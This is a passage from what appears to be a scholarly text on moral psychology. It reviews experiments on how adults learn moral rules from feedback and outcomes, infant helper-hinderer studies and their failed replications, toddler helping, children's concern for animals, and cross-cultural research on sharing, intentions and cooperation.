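Participants in these studies could read or hear what the rules forbade, allowed or required, but Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, taught rules only by marking answers right or wrong. Their 130 participants imagined that kidnappers held two groups hostage and would free whichever group the participant chose and kill the other. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. Both groups always contained the same number of people, but one die had more spots. For some participants, the correct answer was always to save the group on the die with fewer spots, and for others, the group on the die with more. The remaining participants got no feedback.

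Participants who got feedback followed their rule far more often than chance over 30 rounds, and they kept following it for 20 more rounds without feedback. In a second experiment, the researchers made one group of hostages larger than the other in the final rounds. When the rule favoured the smaller group, participants tended to abandon it and save the larger group.

It is debatable whether participants had learned a moral rule or only which answers the computer counted as correct. The number of spots is no reason to let anyone die, and people may have followed the rule because nothing else distinguished the two groups. Their preference for saving more lives did not come from the training, which had never given them a chance to save more.

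### Learning from how things turn out

A computer showed Kusev's participants which answer was correct, but in ordinary life people often have to judge for themselves how a decision turned out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, studied this kind of learning in four experiments with 2,328 participants, almost all of them in Britain. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas based on historical events, in which a moral rule supported one option and cost-benefit reasoning supported the other.

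In one dilemma you are climbing a rope ladder on a sinking ferry in 1987. A man just below you has frozen with fear or cold, and nobody can get past him. If you push him off he will probably die, but the people behind him will be able to escape. After choosing, participants read what happened. In one condition the cost-benefit option always succeeded, so pushing the man saved the others and leaving him there doomed them all. In the other, the rule-following option always did. If you left the man alone, he soon fell off and the others escaped, but if you pushed him, he brought the ladder down with him.

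In the first experiment, with 387 participants, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last when that option always succeeded. When rule-following always succeeded, the share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The outcomes changed some people's choices, but 44.3% still chose the cost-benefit option in the last dilemma although it had failed every time they had tried it.

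Before choosing, participants also rated how morally right each proposed act was. These ratings changed less than the choices did. The change was not statistically significant in the second experiment, though an analysis of all the experiments together found an effect. The evidence that people's choices changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that their moral intuitions, which are judgments, changed. Someone might decide to push the man while still feeling that it is wrong.

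#### Strategies and actions

A participant who pushes the man and sees the others escape could conclude that it is better to act than to stand by, or that it is better to weigh costs and benefits than to follow rules. The researchers chose dilemmas that would separate these two lessons. In eight of them, the cost-benefit option was to act, for example by pushing the man. In the other five, the rule-following option was to act, for example by resigning from a job as a vet who experiments on animals to develop vaccines. Someone who had learned to act would push the man and resign, while someone who had learned to weigh costs and benefits would push the man but keep the job, since the vaccines could save many more animals than the research harms.

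In the model that fitted best overall, the learner estimates how often each strategy leads to a good outcome:

estimated chance of success = (good outcomes + *a*) / (all outcomes + 2*a*).

The number *a* measures how firmly she expects even odds at the start. If *a* is 2, three good outcomes in a row raise her estimate for cost-benefit reasoning from 50% to 5/7, or about 71%, and she becomes more likely to use it in the next dilemma, whatever its subject. A learner who learns about actions keeps the same kind of tally for acting and not acting. Maier and colleagues fitted both versions to each person's choices, along with model-free versions and versions with no learning. The table gives the estimated share of participants whose choices were best explained by learning about strategies.

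| | Cost-benefit reasoning succeeded | Rule-following succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 89.4% | 27.9% |
| Experiment 3 | 92.5% | 35.8% |
| Experiment 4 | 85.5% | 41.9% |

When rule-following succeeded, most people's choices fitted learning about actions instead. The researchers suggest this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas there are many moral rules, and the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. A participant who finds that refusing to kill leads to good outcomes has learned little about whether refusing to commit fraud does. This explanation is plausible, and the researchers found no sign that participants took the outcomes less seriously in one condition than in the other. An experiment that kept the same rule throughout would test the explanation more directly.

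The researchers conclude that at most about 5% of people stick to moral rules regardless of consequences, because some kind of learning explained nearly everyone else's choices better than no learning did. This conclusion seems too strong, since a person can change her mind about a ferry after reading a series of stories designed to teach one lesson and still refuse to torture anyone, no matter how well torture had worked in the past.

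#### Beyond the thirteen dilemmas

If people learn about strategies, the effects should appear in decisions unrelated to ferries or vets. In each of the first three experiments, participants who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed afterwards agreed more with general statements in favour of harming some people to help others. In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between two charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's decision. One charity promotes trials in which healthy volunteers are deliberately infected to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional medical research. Participants gave the first charity an average of £97.70 if they had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed and £86.73 if they had seen rule-following succeed.

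That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, one-sided). The third experiment had more than twice as many participants and three donation decisions. It found no significant effect across all participants (p = 0.061), but it did find a clear effect among those whose choices showed strong evidence of learning about strategies.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers disguised the follow-up as an unrelated study from another university, which participants took about two hours later on average. Of the 811 people who completed both parts, 727 remained after exclusions. Those who had learned about strategies again differed in their moral opinions and donations, which makes it unlikely that they were just trying to please the experimenter.

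Focusing on people who learned about strategies creates a different problem. Researchers assigned people to the two conditions at random, but the conditions affected who learned about strategies. The strategy learners in the two conditions may therefore have differed before the experiment began. For instance, people who already liked rules may have been especially likely to learn that following rules works. The results for general moral opinions in the first three experiments avoid this problem because they hold for all participants together. The evidence that the lessons affect donations is weaker.

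#### What changed, and what did the teaching

On the model-free account, a person who keeps breaking rules with bad results should come to dislike the act of breaking them, even when it is harmless. To test this, the researchers asked participants in the second experiment to imagine being an actor who points a prop gun at a colleague's face and pulls the trigger. Participants who had seen rule-breaking fail felt no worse about it than those who had seen it succeed. Thirteen short stories might be too few to change an aversion built up over a lifetime, so this is not strong evidence that such learning never happens.

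People's predictions did change. Participants who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed predicted better outcomes from following it in new dilemmas than the other participants did. This fits model-based learning, though the researchers acknowledge that people may first come to dislike an option and then infer that it will probably go badly.

After reading each outcome, participants rated it from −100 (extremely bad) to +100 (extremely good), and the models used these ratings as their reward signal. If a participant rated every outcome at zero because she didn't care who drowned, the models would learn nothing from her ratings. The experiments therefore show people learning how to bring about results they already consider good.

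Of the participants who answered a question about their feelings, 90% said that the outcomes made them feel good or bad, and those who reported such feelings showed more evidence of learning about strategies. Someone could rate a drowning as bad only because she knows that other people would, but caring about the passengers probably helped most participants learn.

### Working out a rule nobody taught

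People sometimes condemn an act that breaks no rule and harms nobody, such as taking one flower from a large bush in a public park. Many would object by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people judge acts this way.

The researchers define universalization as asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do an act, rather than if everyone did it. The answer depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it was permissible. This explains why it isn't wrong to be a dentist, even though society would collapse if everybody became one. Most people already feel free to become dentists and don't want to, so the result is harmless.

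In the main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook lets its user catch many more fish. If fewer than three people start using it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else is going to. In one version, the others aren't interested because they already have enough fish. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish.

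76% of people said John could use the hook when nobody else was interested, but only 44% said so when everybody was. His act has the same effects in both versions, and there is no rule against the hook in either, so judging only by actual consequences or existing rules would not explain the difference. The results cover about 600 people, after the researchers excluded nearly 400 others who failed questions about the story.

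A second experiment, with 250 participants, addressed the possibility that participants had inferred community disapproval from the fact that nineteen people were refraining. This time, John's neighbours were all interested in the hooks but committed to traditional methods. When too many hooks would wipe out the fish, 51% of participants said John could use one, compared with 93% when the lake could support any number. Disapproval alone doesn't explain this difference, because the neighbours refused the hooks in both cases.

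Levine and colleagues express universalization as a formula. Let *U*(*n*) be how well things go for everyone if *n* people do the act, and let *m* be the number who would do it if they felt free to. Then

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (*U*(0) − *U*(*m*)) + β)).

τ sets how much the difference in outcomes matters, and β sets how strict people are when there is no difference. Suppose τ = 2, β = −1, and losing the fish lowers *U* from 0 to −1. If only two people want the hook, *U*(2) is 0 and the probability of calling John's act acceptable is 73%. If ten people want it, *U*(10) is −1 and the probability drops to 27%. The drop should come at the lake's limit. When the researchers varied the limit and the number of interested people, participants who changed their answers mostly did so near the limit, as predicted.

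The analysis of that experiment excluded half of the 700 people recruited because they failed the control questions. Of the rest, only 27% changed their answers, while 55% always said John could use the hook and 18% always said he couldn't. So universalization is one method that some people use for some problems. It works poorly for other problems, since few people would explain what is wrong with punching someone by imagining that everybody did it.

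#### Is the verdict derived?

If people derive a judgment from a principle, the judgment should change when a feature mentioned in the principle changes, even in an unfamiliar case. The fishing verdicts meet this test fairly well. Participants could not have learned a rule about an imaginary hook, and their answers depended on how many people were interested in using it and on the lake's limit, as universalization requires. Once someone has concluded that John shouldn't use the hook, they also have a new rule, which they can teach to people who never do the reasoning themselves.

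A familiar rule about fairness could explain some of the same results. John gets extra fish only because his neighbours hold back, and most people have learned to disapprove of those who take advantage of others' restraint. That rule doesn't count against John when nobody else wants the hook, or when the lake has no limit and the neighbours' restraint achieves nothing, so it predicts much the same pattern. When the researchers asked another group why John's act was wrong, 86% accepted the explanation about everyone doing it, but 56% also accepted that it was unfair. Even if participants relied on the fairness rule, they would have had to work out that it applied to the hook.

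Participants considered everyone's welfare, not only self-interest, when they derived the rule. In another version, John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would increase his profits. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die, which would hurt the fishermen but not John. When the fishermen also wanted to use the oil, 42% of participants approved of John's using it, compared with 71% when the fishermen did not. The derivation therefore starts from the premise that other people count, but it doesn't explain why anyone accepts that premise.

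People may also learn the method itself. Parents and teachers often ask children what would happen if everybody did that. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought people rarely reason this way without training in philosophy, but Levine and colleagues found signs of it in children aged 4 to 11. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to call this okay if nobody else wanted a stone than if all the other children did. The effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged two such stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. Even the 4-year-olds, who have had less time than adults to learn the method, may well have heard a parent or teacher ask the question.

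### What the participants already had

The adults in these experiments revised their expectations about rules, or changed how they made decisions, in a single session (about 22 minutes in Maier's first experiment). This is evidence against the idea that moral rules and strategies are fixed by adulthood, though nobody followed the participants long enough to know whether the changes lasted a week.

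Nativists can accept these results, because they claim that children need innate help to acquire their first moral rules. Adults in an experiment already have decades of experience and a full set of concepts, including intention, permission and blame, so they can immediately understand "this is against the rule". When an adult learns a new rule from four examples, this shows that general methods of inference are powerful once those concepts are in place, which is the part of Nichols's theory that his critics dispute least.

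The participants also brought whatever concern for others they already had. A carer who steals from her patients could do as well as anyone at working out who may wear a ribbon or which barn Marky may visit. She could also predict that the fish will die if everyone uses the hook, and perhaps that other people will therefore blame John, without caring what happens to the people at the lake. None of these experiments tried to make participants care about someone whose welfare had meant nothing to them before.

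## Evidence from infants and children

Adults bring decades of experience to an experiment, so psychologists have turned to babies to learn what people start with. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden disc with large eyes that tried to climb a steep hill and kept slipping back. Sometimes another shape came up from below and pushed the climber to the top, and sometimes a different shape came down and pushed it to the bottom. The babies watched these scenes until they lost interest, and then an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer to see which one they reached for.

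All 12 of the 6-month-olds and 14 of the 16 10-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies chose at random, at least 26 of the 28 would pick the helper in only about one in 660,000 experiments. Other babies preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and a neutral shape to the hinderer, so helping seemed to attract them and hindering to put them off.

The science journalist Jason Goldman, in *origins of morality puppet show style*, quotes the researchers' argument that the babies resembled moral judges because they had no stake in what happened to the climber. The researchers also said the babies' young age supported the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. Hamlin went further in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, proposing an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits what people can later learn from experience.

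Even at face value, though, the result concerns whom babies approach. A baby could pass this test without caring about the climber's welfare, because even a purely selfish baby would benefit from choosing a helper for company, just as a reef fish benefits from choosing an honest cleaner. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom themselves introduced the ability as a way of telling friend from foe.

### Attempts to repeat the result

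Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. Babies might like the bouncing, and so like whichever shape they had seen just before it. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce after the hinderer's push instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that babies need to see what the climber is trying to do. In her new experiments, babies preferred the helper when the climber kept its eyes on the top of the hill, whether or not it bounced.

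Other laboratories had trouble finding this preference. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate a study in which 75% of 9-month-olds chose the helper in a puppet show about opening a box. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports a replication of the hill experiment, conducted with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which half of the 32 toddlers reached for the helper.

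The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of the babies who saw one shape help a climber up a hill and another push it down, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control condition, the shapes pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of babies chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

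Even if only half of the 567 babies saw the version with the climber, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The true rate under these conditions could therefore be 55%, but it is very unlikely to be near the 93% of the original study.

Babies this young may have no such preference, or only a very weak one. If so, something other than luck probably explains why 26 of 28 babies chose the helper in 2007, perhaps the bouncing or some other unintended feature of the procedure.

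The ManyBabies infants may instead have had a preference that the experiment failed to detect. The babies in the 2007 study watched a live show with wooden shapes and then reached for those same shapes. The ManyBabies infants watched a video, so they had to connect the characters on a screen with the objects in front of them. A baby who didn't follow the video would choose at random, just like a baby who had no preference. Dozens of teams also had to get babies to make a clear choice, and the analysis left out 44% of the babies tested.

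Video is unlikely to be the whole problem. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, tested 24 babies at home over video calls. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave the ball back while another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on the screen for 30 seconds, the babies looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. But these babies were mostly older than the ManyBabies infants, the story was different, and the babies did not have to reach for anything, so it is unclear which difference mattered. In *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin discussed her recent struggles to repeat classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

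The preference also seems fragile. When one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and the babies gave no sign of having noticed the change. Another group, which saw the inconsistent act first, showed no preference. Parents and siblings are much less consistent than these rabbits, so it is hard to see how an 11-month-old could use this preference to judge the people around her.

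### Five-day-olds

By six months, a baby has seen a lot of helping. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested babies who were five days old on average, at a hospital in Catania. The newborns were shown two animations side by side. In each, a grey ball tried twice to get up a slope and slipped back. Then a second ball pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other.

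The 18 newborns looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1, and 14 of them looked longer at the helping. Another 18 saw versions in which the first ball never moved by itself, so it was not being helped, and they showed no reliable preference overall. A preregistered repeat of the main condition gave almost the same result, with averages of 45.2 and 28.2 seconds, and 14 of 18 newborns again looked longer at the helping. The team had planned to repeat the control condition too, but the first author moved universities and lost access to newborns.

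These babies can hardly have learned the difference by watching people help each other, so the result is better evidence of an unlearned preference than anything from 6-month-olds. Geraci and colleagues don't claim that the preference is moral. Newborns may like to see one thing act in line with another, which helpers generally do. They might even prefer motion that continues in the same direction, since the helped ball keeps going up while the hindered one has to turn back. The control doesn't rule this out, because the first ball makes no attempt to climb in it. (This explanation works less well for an earlier experiment, in which newborns preferred a ball that approached another to one that backed away. They showed no preference there when the other ball was lifeless, although the moving ball turned back in just the same way.)

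Looking is also an ambiguous measure. Psychologists often treat a baby's longer look as a sign of surprise, but in these experiments they treat it as a sign of preference. Newborns cannot reach for the ball they like, so it is difficult to check this interpretation.

### Why toddlers help

Toddlers can act on behalf of others, which gives better evidence of what the toddlers want. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and strained to reach it, or bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Of the 24 children, all about 18 months old, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had asked. They rarely fetched a peg he had thrown down on purpose, so they were responding to what he was trying to do.

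Toddlers also seem to notice who needs help most. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, showed 16-month-olds two characters pushing boulders up hills, one much steeper than the other. Afterwards, 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the shape that had helped the character on the steeper hill. In another experiment, toddlers preferred whoever had helped the weaker of two characters. But the toddlers may have understood who was struggling without being concerned for them.

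In a 2008 study by Warneken and Tomasello, 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if toddlers helped in order to get something. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured the pupils of 2-year-olds, which widen when a child is aroused. The results suggested that the children were about as relieved when someone else helped the adult as when they did it themselves, and less relieved when nobody helped, so apparently they didn't need credit for helping.

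These results are evidence against the idea that toddlers help because they expect favours in return, but they don't show that toddlers help out of moral concern. A toddler who likes to see tasks finished would also fetch the peg, and would be just as satisfied if someone else fetched it.

Comforting is a better test because there may be no task to finish. In 2010 Margarita Svetlova and her colleagues compared how 18- and 30-month-olds responded when an adult needed an object to complete a task or to feel better, such as a blanket when she was cold. The younger children helped readily with tasks but needed much more prompting to relieve discomfort. The older children were better at both. Both age groups found it hardest to give up something of their own. This would make sense if toddlers give other people a small positive welfare weight, enough for them to carry a blanket across a room but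 often too little for them to give up their own.

Possible signs of concern appear much earlier. Geraci and colleagues cite evidence that newborns become more distressed at another newborn's cry than at their own, and that some 3-month-olds show concern for others in distress that predicts how helpful they will be later. The newborns may only want the noise to stop. The link between early concern and later helping is more interesting, though it could reflect a child's temperament, her parents' behaviour or both.

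Experience affects how much toddlers help. Audun Dahl and his colleagues reported in 2017 that encouragement and praise made 13- and 14-month-olds help more. In a 2014 study by Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck, 1- and 2-year-olds helped an adult more after rolling a ball back and forth with her than after playing beside her with separate toys. Neither experiment shows that experience can create concern where there was none. The encouraged babies may have already wanted to help, and learned only how to do it or that adults welcome it.

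How adults treat a baby may also influence what the baby expects of others. Susan Johnson, Dweck and Frances Chen (2007) showed 12- to 16-month-olds a large shape that left a small one behind. The small shape then cried. Babies securely attached to their mothers looked longer when the large shape didn't come back, as if surprised, but insecurely attached babies did not. *Variability in social reasoning* points out that studies of babies' social expectations seem to support both universal patterns and individual differences. The attachment result fits the idea that babies learn what to expect of carers from the care they receive. The explanation could also be genetic, since mothers and babies share genes that may affect both attachment and expectations.

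### Learning to leave animals out

People often think of moral growth as a circle that starts with the family and widens to include strangers and then animals. In *The developmental origins of moral concern* (2018), Neldner and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking 151 children aged 4 to 10 to place pictures of 24 people, animals and parts of the environment on a circle with three levels of concern.

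Older children made finer distinctions than younger children but did not show more concern overall. They placed more of the pictures in the outer parts of the circle, while younger children tended to treat things as simply in or out. Older children also showed more concern for vulnerable people, such as the sick and disabled, and favoured humans over other forms of life more strongly.

In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks and colleagues (2021) report two studies, with a total of 622 participants, that asked 5- to 9-year-olds and adults to choose between saving varying numbers of people and varying numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Children often chose to save several dogs instead of one human, and many valued a dog's life as highly as a person's. They valued pigs less, but most would still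 save ten pigs over one human.

Suppose people make these choices by adding up welfare. An adult who saves one person rather than a hundred pigs must then count a pig at less than a hundredth of a person. A child who saves ten pigs must count each at more than a tenth, so the two differ by a factor of more than ten. (Many adults probably aren't adding anything up, and think that a human life comes before any number of animals.)

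Young children put humans first less often than adults do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if everyone began by caring only about humans and later learned to include animals. Wilks and colleagues therefore think people probably acquire the strong priority for humans from their society. A child in a country where most people eat meat learns which animals are food, and she hears adults condemn cruelty to people and pets but rarely object to slaughtering pigs. She might infer a rule against harm that leaves pigs out, by the same statistical reasoning that can teach her a narrow rule about spilled water. She might also copy the low weights her parents give to farm animals, as in the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues.

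In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2023) compared 9- to 11-year-olds with adults in Britain. The children were less likely to class farm animals as food, thought people should treat these animals better, and found it less acceptable to eat them.

Exclusion could therefore be learned as well as inclusion, but there are other explanations. Adults know more about how human and animal minds differ, and may give more thought to a dead person's family and lost future. They might have reached their view by reasoning about these differences, without being taught to care less about animals. Children also grow up with books and films full of talking animals. If these stories make them overestimate what animals think and feel, children may have learned their greater concern for animals. Studies could help separate these explanations by comparing children from farms, vegetarian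 homes and homes with pets, ideally following the same children as they grow up.

None of this explains where concern comes from. Society can teach a child to care less about pigs only if she already cares about them, but a five-year-old has had years to learn to care.

### What age can show about learning

The age at which a trait appears limits how much experience could have shaped it. A 5-day-old watching one ball push another has had very little experience, but a 6-month-old has been awake for more than 1,500 hours, and during many of them someone was feeding, carrying or comforting her. We can't tell from her age alone whether that is enough to learn a preference for helpers, because that also depends on how quickly babies learn.

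Even a trait present at birth may have been learned, because babies hear voices and taste flavours in the womb and remember some of them. Such learning does not explain a preference among moving pictures, however. A trait that appears early is also not necessarily moral. For example, newborns look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, but this preference is not a moral judgment.

Late appearance is also weak evidence that a trait is learned. Puberty takes more than a decade to arrive, and no one has to teach it. An innate preference for helpers could develop after a baby's first year, so the ManyBabies result wouldn't refute nativism even if it showed conclusively that younger babies have no such preference. Adults' tendency to prioritize humans over animals also appears late, which leaves time for children to learn it, but the case for learning depends more on what their societies teach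 them about animals.

Controlling an animal's experience is a better test of whether a preference is learned than recording the animal's age. Geraci and colleagues cite experiments with newly hatched chicks that had never seen another creature. Female chicks may avoid an aggressor more than its victim, which they could not have learned from watching other birds. Researchers can't raise a baby that way, so they have to add experience, as Dahl's team did with encouragement, or find children whose upbringings already differ.

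## Evidence from differences between societies

Children in different societies are raised differently, so researchers can compare them without having to create those differences. If a moral judgment varies with the society people grew up in, they probably learned it. But one innate disposition can also produce different judgments in different circumstances, much as people tan more in sunnier places without being taught to. A judgment found everywhere is harder to interpret, since it may be innate or may come from experiences that all children share, such as finding out that hitting hurts.

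### Sharing

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely selfish person would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students usually offer 40% to 50%. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports how people played this and similar games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some of the Au and Gnau in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts you in the giver's debt.

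According to *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a short report on the same project, pure self-interest failed to predict behaviour in any of the societies. People cooperated more in societies where they bought and sold more in markets and had more to gain from working together. Machiguenga families mostly provide for themselves, while people in Lamalera have to work together to catch whales. People could easily learn habits of cooperation from such daily dealings. However, the offers are a poor measure of how much proposers care about the other player, since a proposer may be generous only because he fears rejection.

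The Dictator Game removes that fear because the recipient has no say. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports results from a simple version played by 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17, in eight societies that included cities, farming communities and Hadza foragers. Each person chose whether to keep two rewards or give one to an anonymous, absent person. Among adults, 54% of the Americans gave one away, compared with 20% of both the Hadza and the Shuar of Ecuador. In seven of the societies, the researchers also asked adults whether the generous or the selfish choice was more correct. People shared more if they thought sharing was correct, and also if others in their society generally thought so.

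Young children in all eight societies mostly kept both rewards. From about age 8, children's choices began to resemble those of the adults around them, and the resemblance was statistically reliable from about age 10. In six of the societies, some children first watched a video of a local adult saying that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the reverse. They shared more after the first message and less after the second, and the way their responses changed with age was much the same across societies. House and colleagues conclude that people have a universal psychology for following norms that vary between societies.

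A learned rule about sharing explains both the adults' choices and the children's better than welfare weights do. Keeping both rewards is worth 2 to you, and sharing is worth 1 + *w*, where *w* is the weight you give the other person's welfare, so you should share only if *w* is at least 1. For welfare weights to explain the adults' choices, more than half of the Americans would have to care about an anonymous stranger at least as much as about themselves, which is implausible. (The threshold falls to 0.5 if a second reward is worth half as much to you as the first.) The children's weights are also unlikely to have changed much during a short video.

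Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested whether children would give up food to avoid inequality. They seated 866 pairs of children face to face and offered them small treats. One child in each pair could accept the division or reject it, and rejecting it left both with nothing. In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them one treat and the other child four, by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but not until about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Children in only three countries (the United States, Canada and Uganda) also came to reject divisions that gave them four treats and the other child one, and they began to do so several years later. The Ugandan schools had a lot of contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why Uganda was among the three.

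Concern for the other child cannot explain either kind of rejection. Rejecting four treats for yourself and one for her leaves you both worse off, so it makes no sense for any positive *w*. Rejecting one for yourself and four for her makes sense only if 1 + 4*w* is below zero, which means *w* is below −0.25. Rejecting a disadvantage, the universal reaction, may therefore have more to do with spite or status than with fairness, a possibility that Blake and colleagues take seriously. Rejecting an advantage looks more like following a rule of equality, or wanting to be seen to follow one. Children in the other societies may learn that rule later, but the study did not test adults.

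Neither experiment shows how children pick up the local rules. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, studied sharing in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live side by side. In middle childhood, children's choices came to match those of adults, both when sharing within their own group and when sharing with the other group. The researchers had expected children to learn how to share within their own group first and with the other group only in adolescence. Of the 66 adults interviewed, the Bandongo mostly said they had learned to share by instruction, and the BaYaka by watching and imitating. These are memories of childhood, so they may not be very accurate.

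### Intentions and accidents

Mikhail's moral grammar includes the principle of double effect, which depends on what an agent intends. If intentions mattered much less in some societies, it would be harder to claim that everyone has the same grammar. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested how much intentions affected the moral judgments of 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. Participants heard about a man who took someone else's bag, poisoned a well, hit somebody or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what people would think of him.

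Across all the societies, intention or motive raised the odds of a verdict one point harsher on a five-point scale about fivefold. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Ukraine, and was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Participants in Los Angeles largely excused a man who hit someone because he wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight, while Yasawans did not excuse him at all.

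The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*. He doubted that words such as "bad" and "punish" mean the same in every language. He noted that the Yasawans gave equally mild ratings to everything in the first set of stories, so they may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also about strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know each other. Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories. This is a large concession, though the Yasawans didn't answer every question alike. Like people in virtually every other society, they were lenient towards a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

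Barrett has since argued that no society simply ignores other people's minds. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that the importance of intention also varies within societies. In the 2016 data, its effect varied about as much from story to story as from society to society. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who believe incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people readily distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Western law sometimes ignores intention too, since a driver can be guilty of speeding without meaning to.

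In another experiment that Barrett and Saxe describe, Yasawans judged accidental harm more harshly than North Americans did, but also responded more when researchers prompted them to consider what people were thinking. Yasawans evidently can take thoughts into account but don't always do so unprompted. Most likely, people everywhere can use intentions to judge an act, and learn from their society when intentions count. Mikhail could accept this if his grammar has settings that experience adjusts, but the more settings it needs, the more moral judgment depends on learning.

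### What seems to be the same everywhere

The best-known evidence for universal moral values comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting others' property. The records showed how people judged such behaviour in 962 cases, and in 961 of them people judged it good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of anyone.

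The agreement is impressive but narrower than it seems. The records of many societies did not mention all seven behaviours, so the survey does not show that every society has all seven values. It also depended on what ethnographers chose to record. Two societies can both admire bravery but disagree about almost everything a brave man may do. The Ilongot youth in Prinz's example, who brought home a stranger's head, was presumably brave, but other societies that admire bravery would condemn what he did. Like the use of fire and clothing, praise for cooperation could also be widespread without being innate.

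Judgments about trolley problems show both agreement and variation between countries. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and their colleagues compared the lever, Loop and footbridge cases. On average, 81% approved of pulling the lever, 72% of using the man on the loop and 51% of pushing the man off the footbridge. The order was the same in every country, and the researchers attributed it to basic mental processes rather than cultural norms. But approval rates varied considerably. People were less willing to sacrifice someone in countries where it is hard to leave friends and associates for new ones. Perhaps people who must live with the same neighbours for decades are more careful not to alarm them.

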